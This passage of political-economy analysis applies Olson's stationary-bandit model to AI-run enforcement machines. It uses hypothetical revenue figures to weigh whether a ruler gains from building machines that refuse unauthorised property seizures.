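With the machines, a faction could in principle make outsiders a promise they can believe, which Olson thought no autocrat could do. It could build the machines so that they would not enforce any seizure without an independent court's approval, and let owners inspect the system. Suppose, as before, that owners' doubts keep the ruler's revenue down to 7 a year. If owners trusted the system, revenue would rise to 10, and protecting owners would be worth 200 to the ruler instead of 140.

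Anyone who can alter the machines can also remove the rule against seizing property, so owners would have to trust the people with that access. The ruler must also want to be bound by the rule. If a seizure would cut his revenue to 4, he gains by giving up the ability to seize. If AI-run production would leave him with 9 instead, seizing is worth 231, and he does better by keeping that ability.
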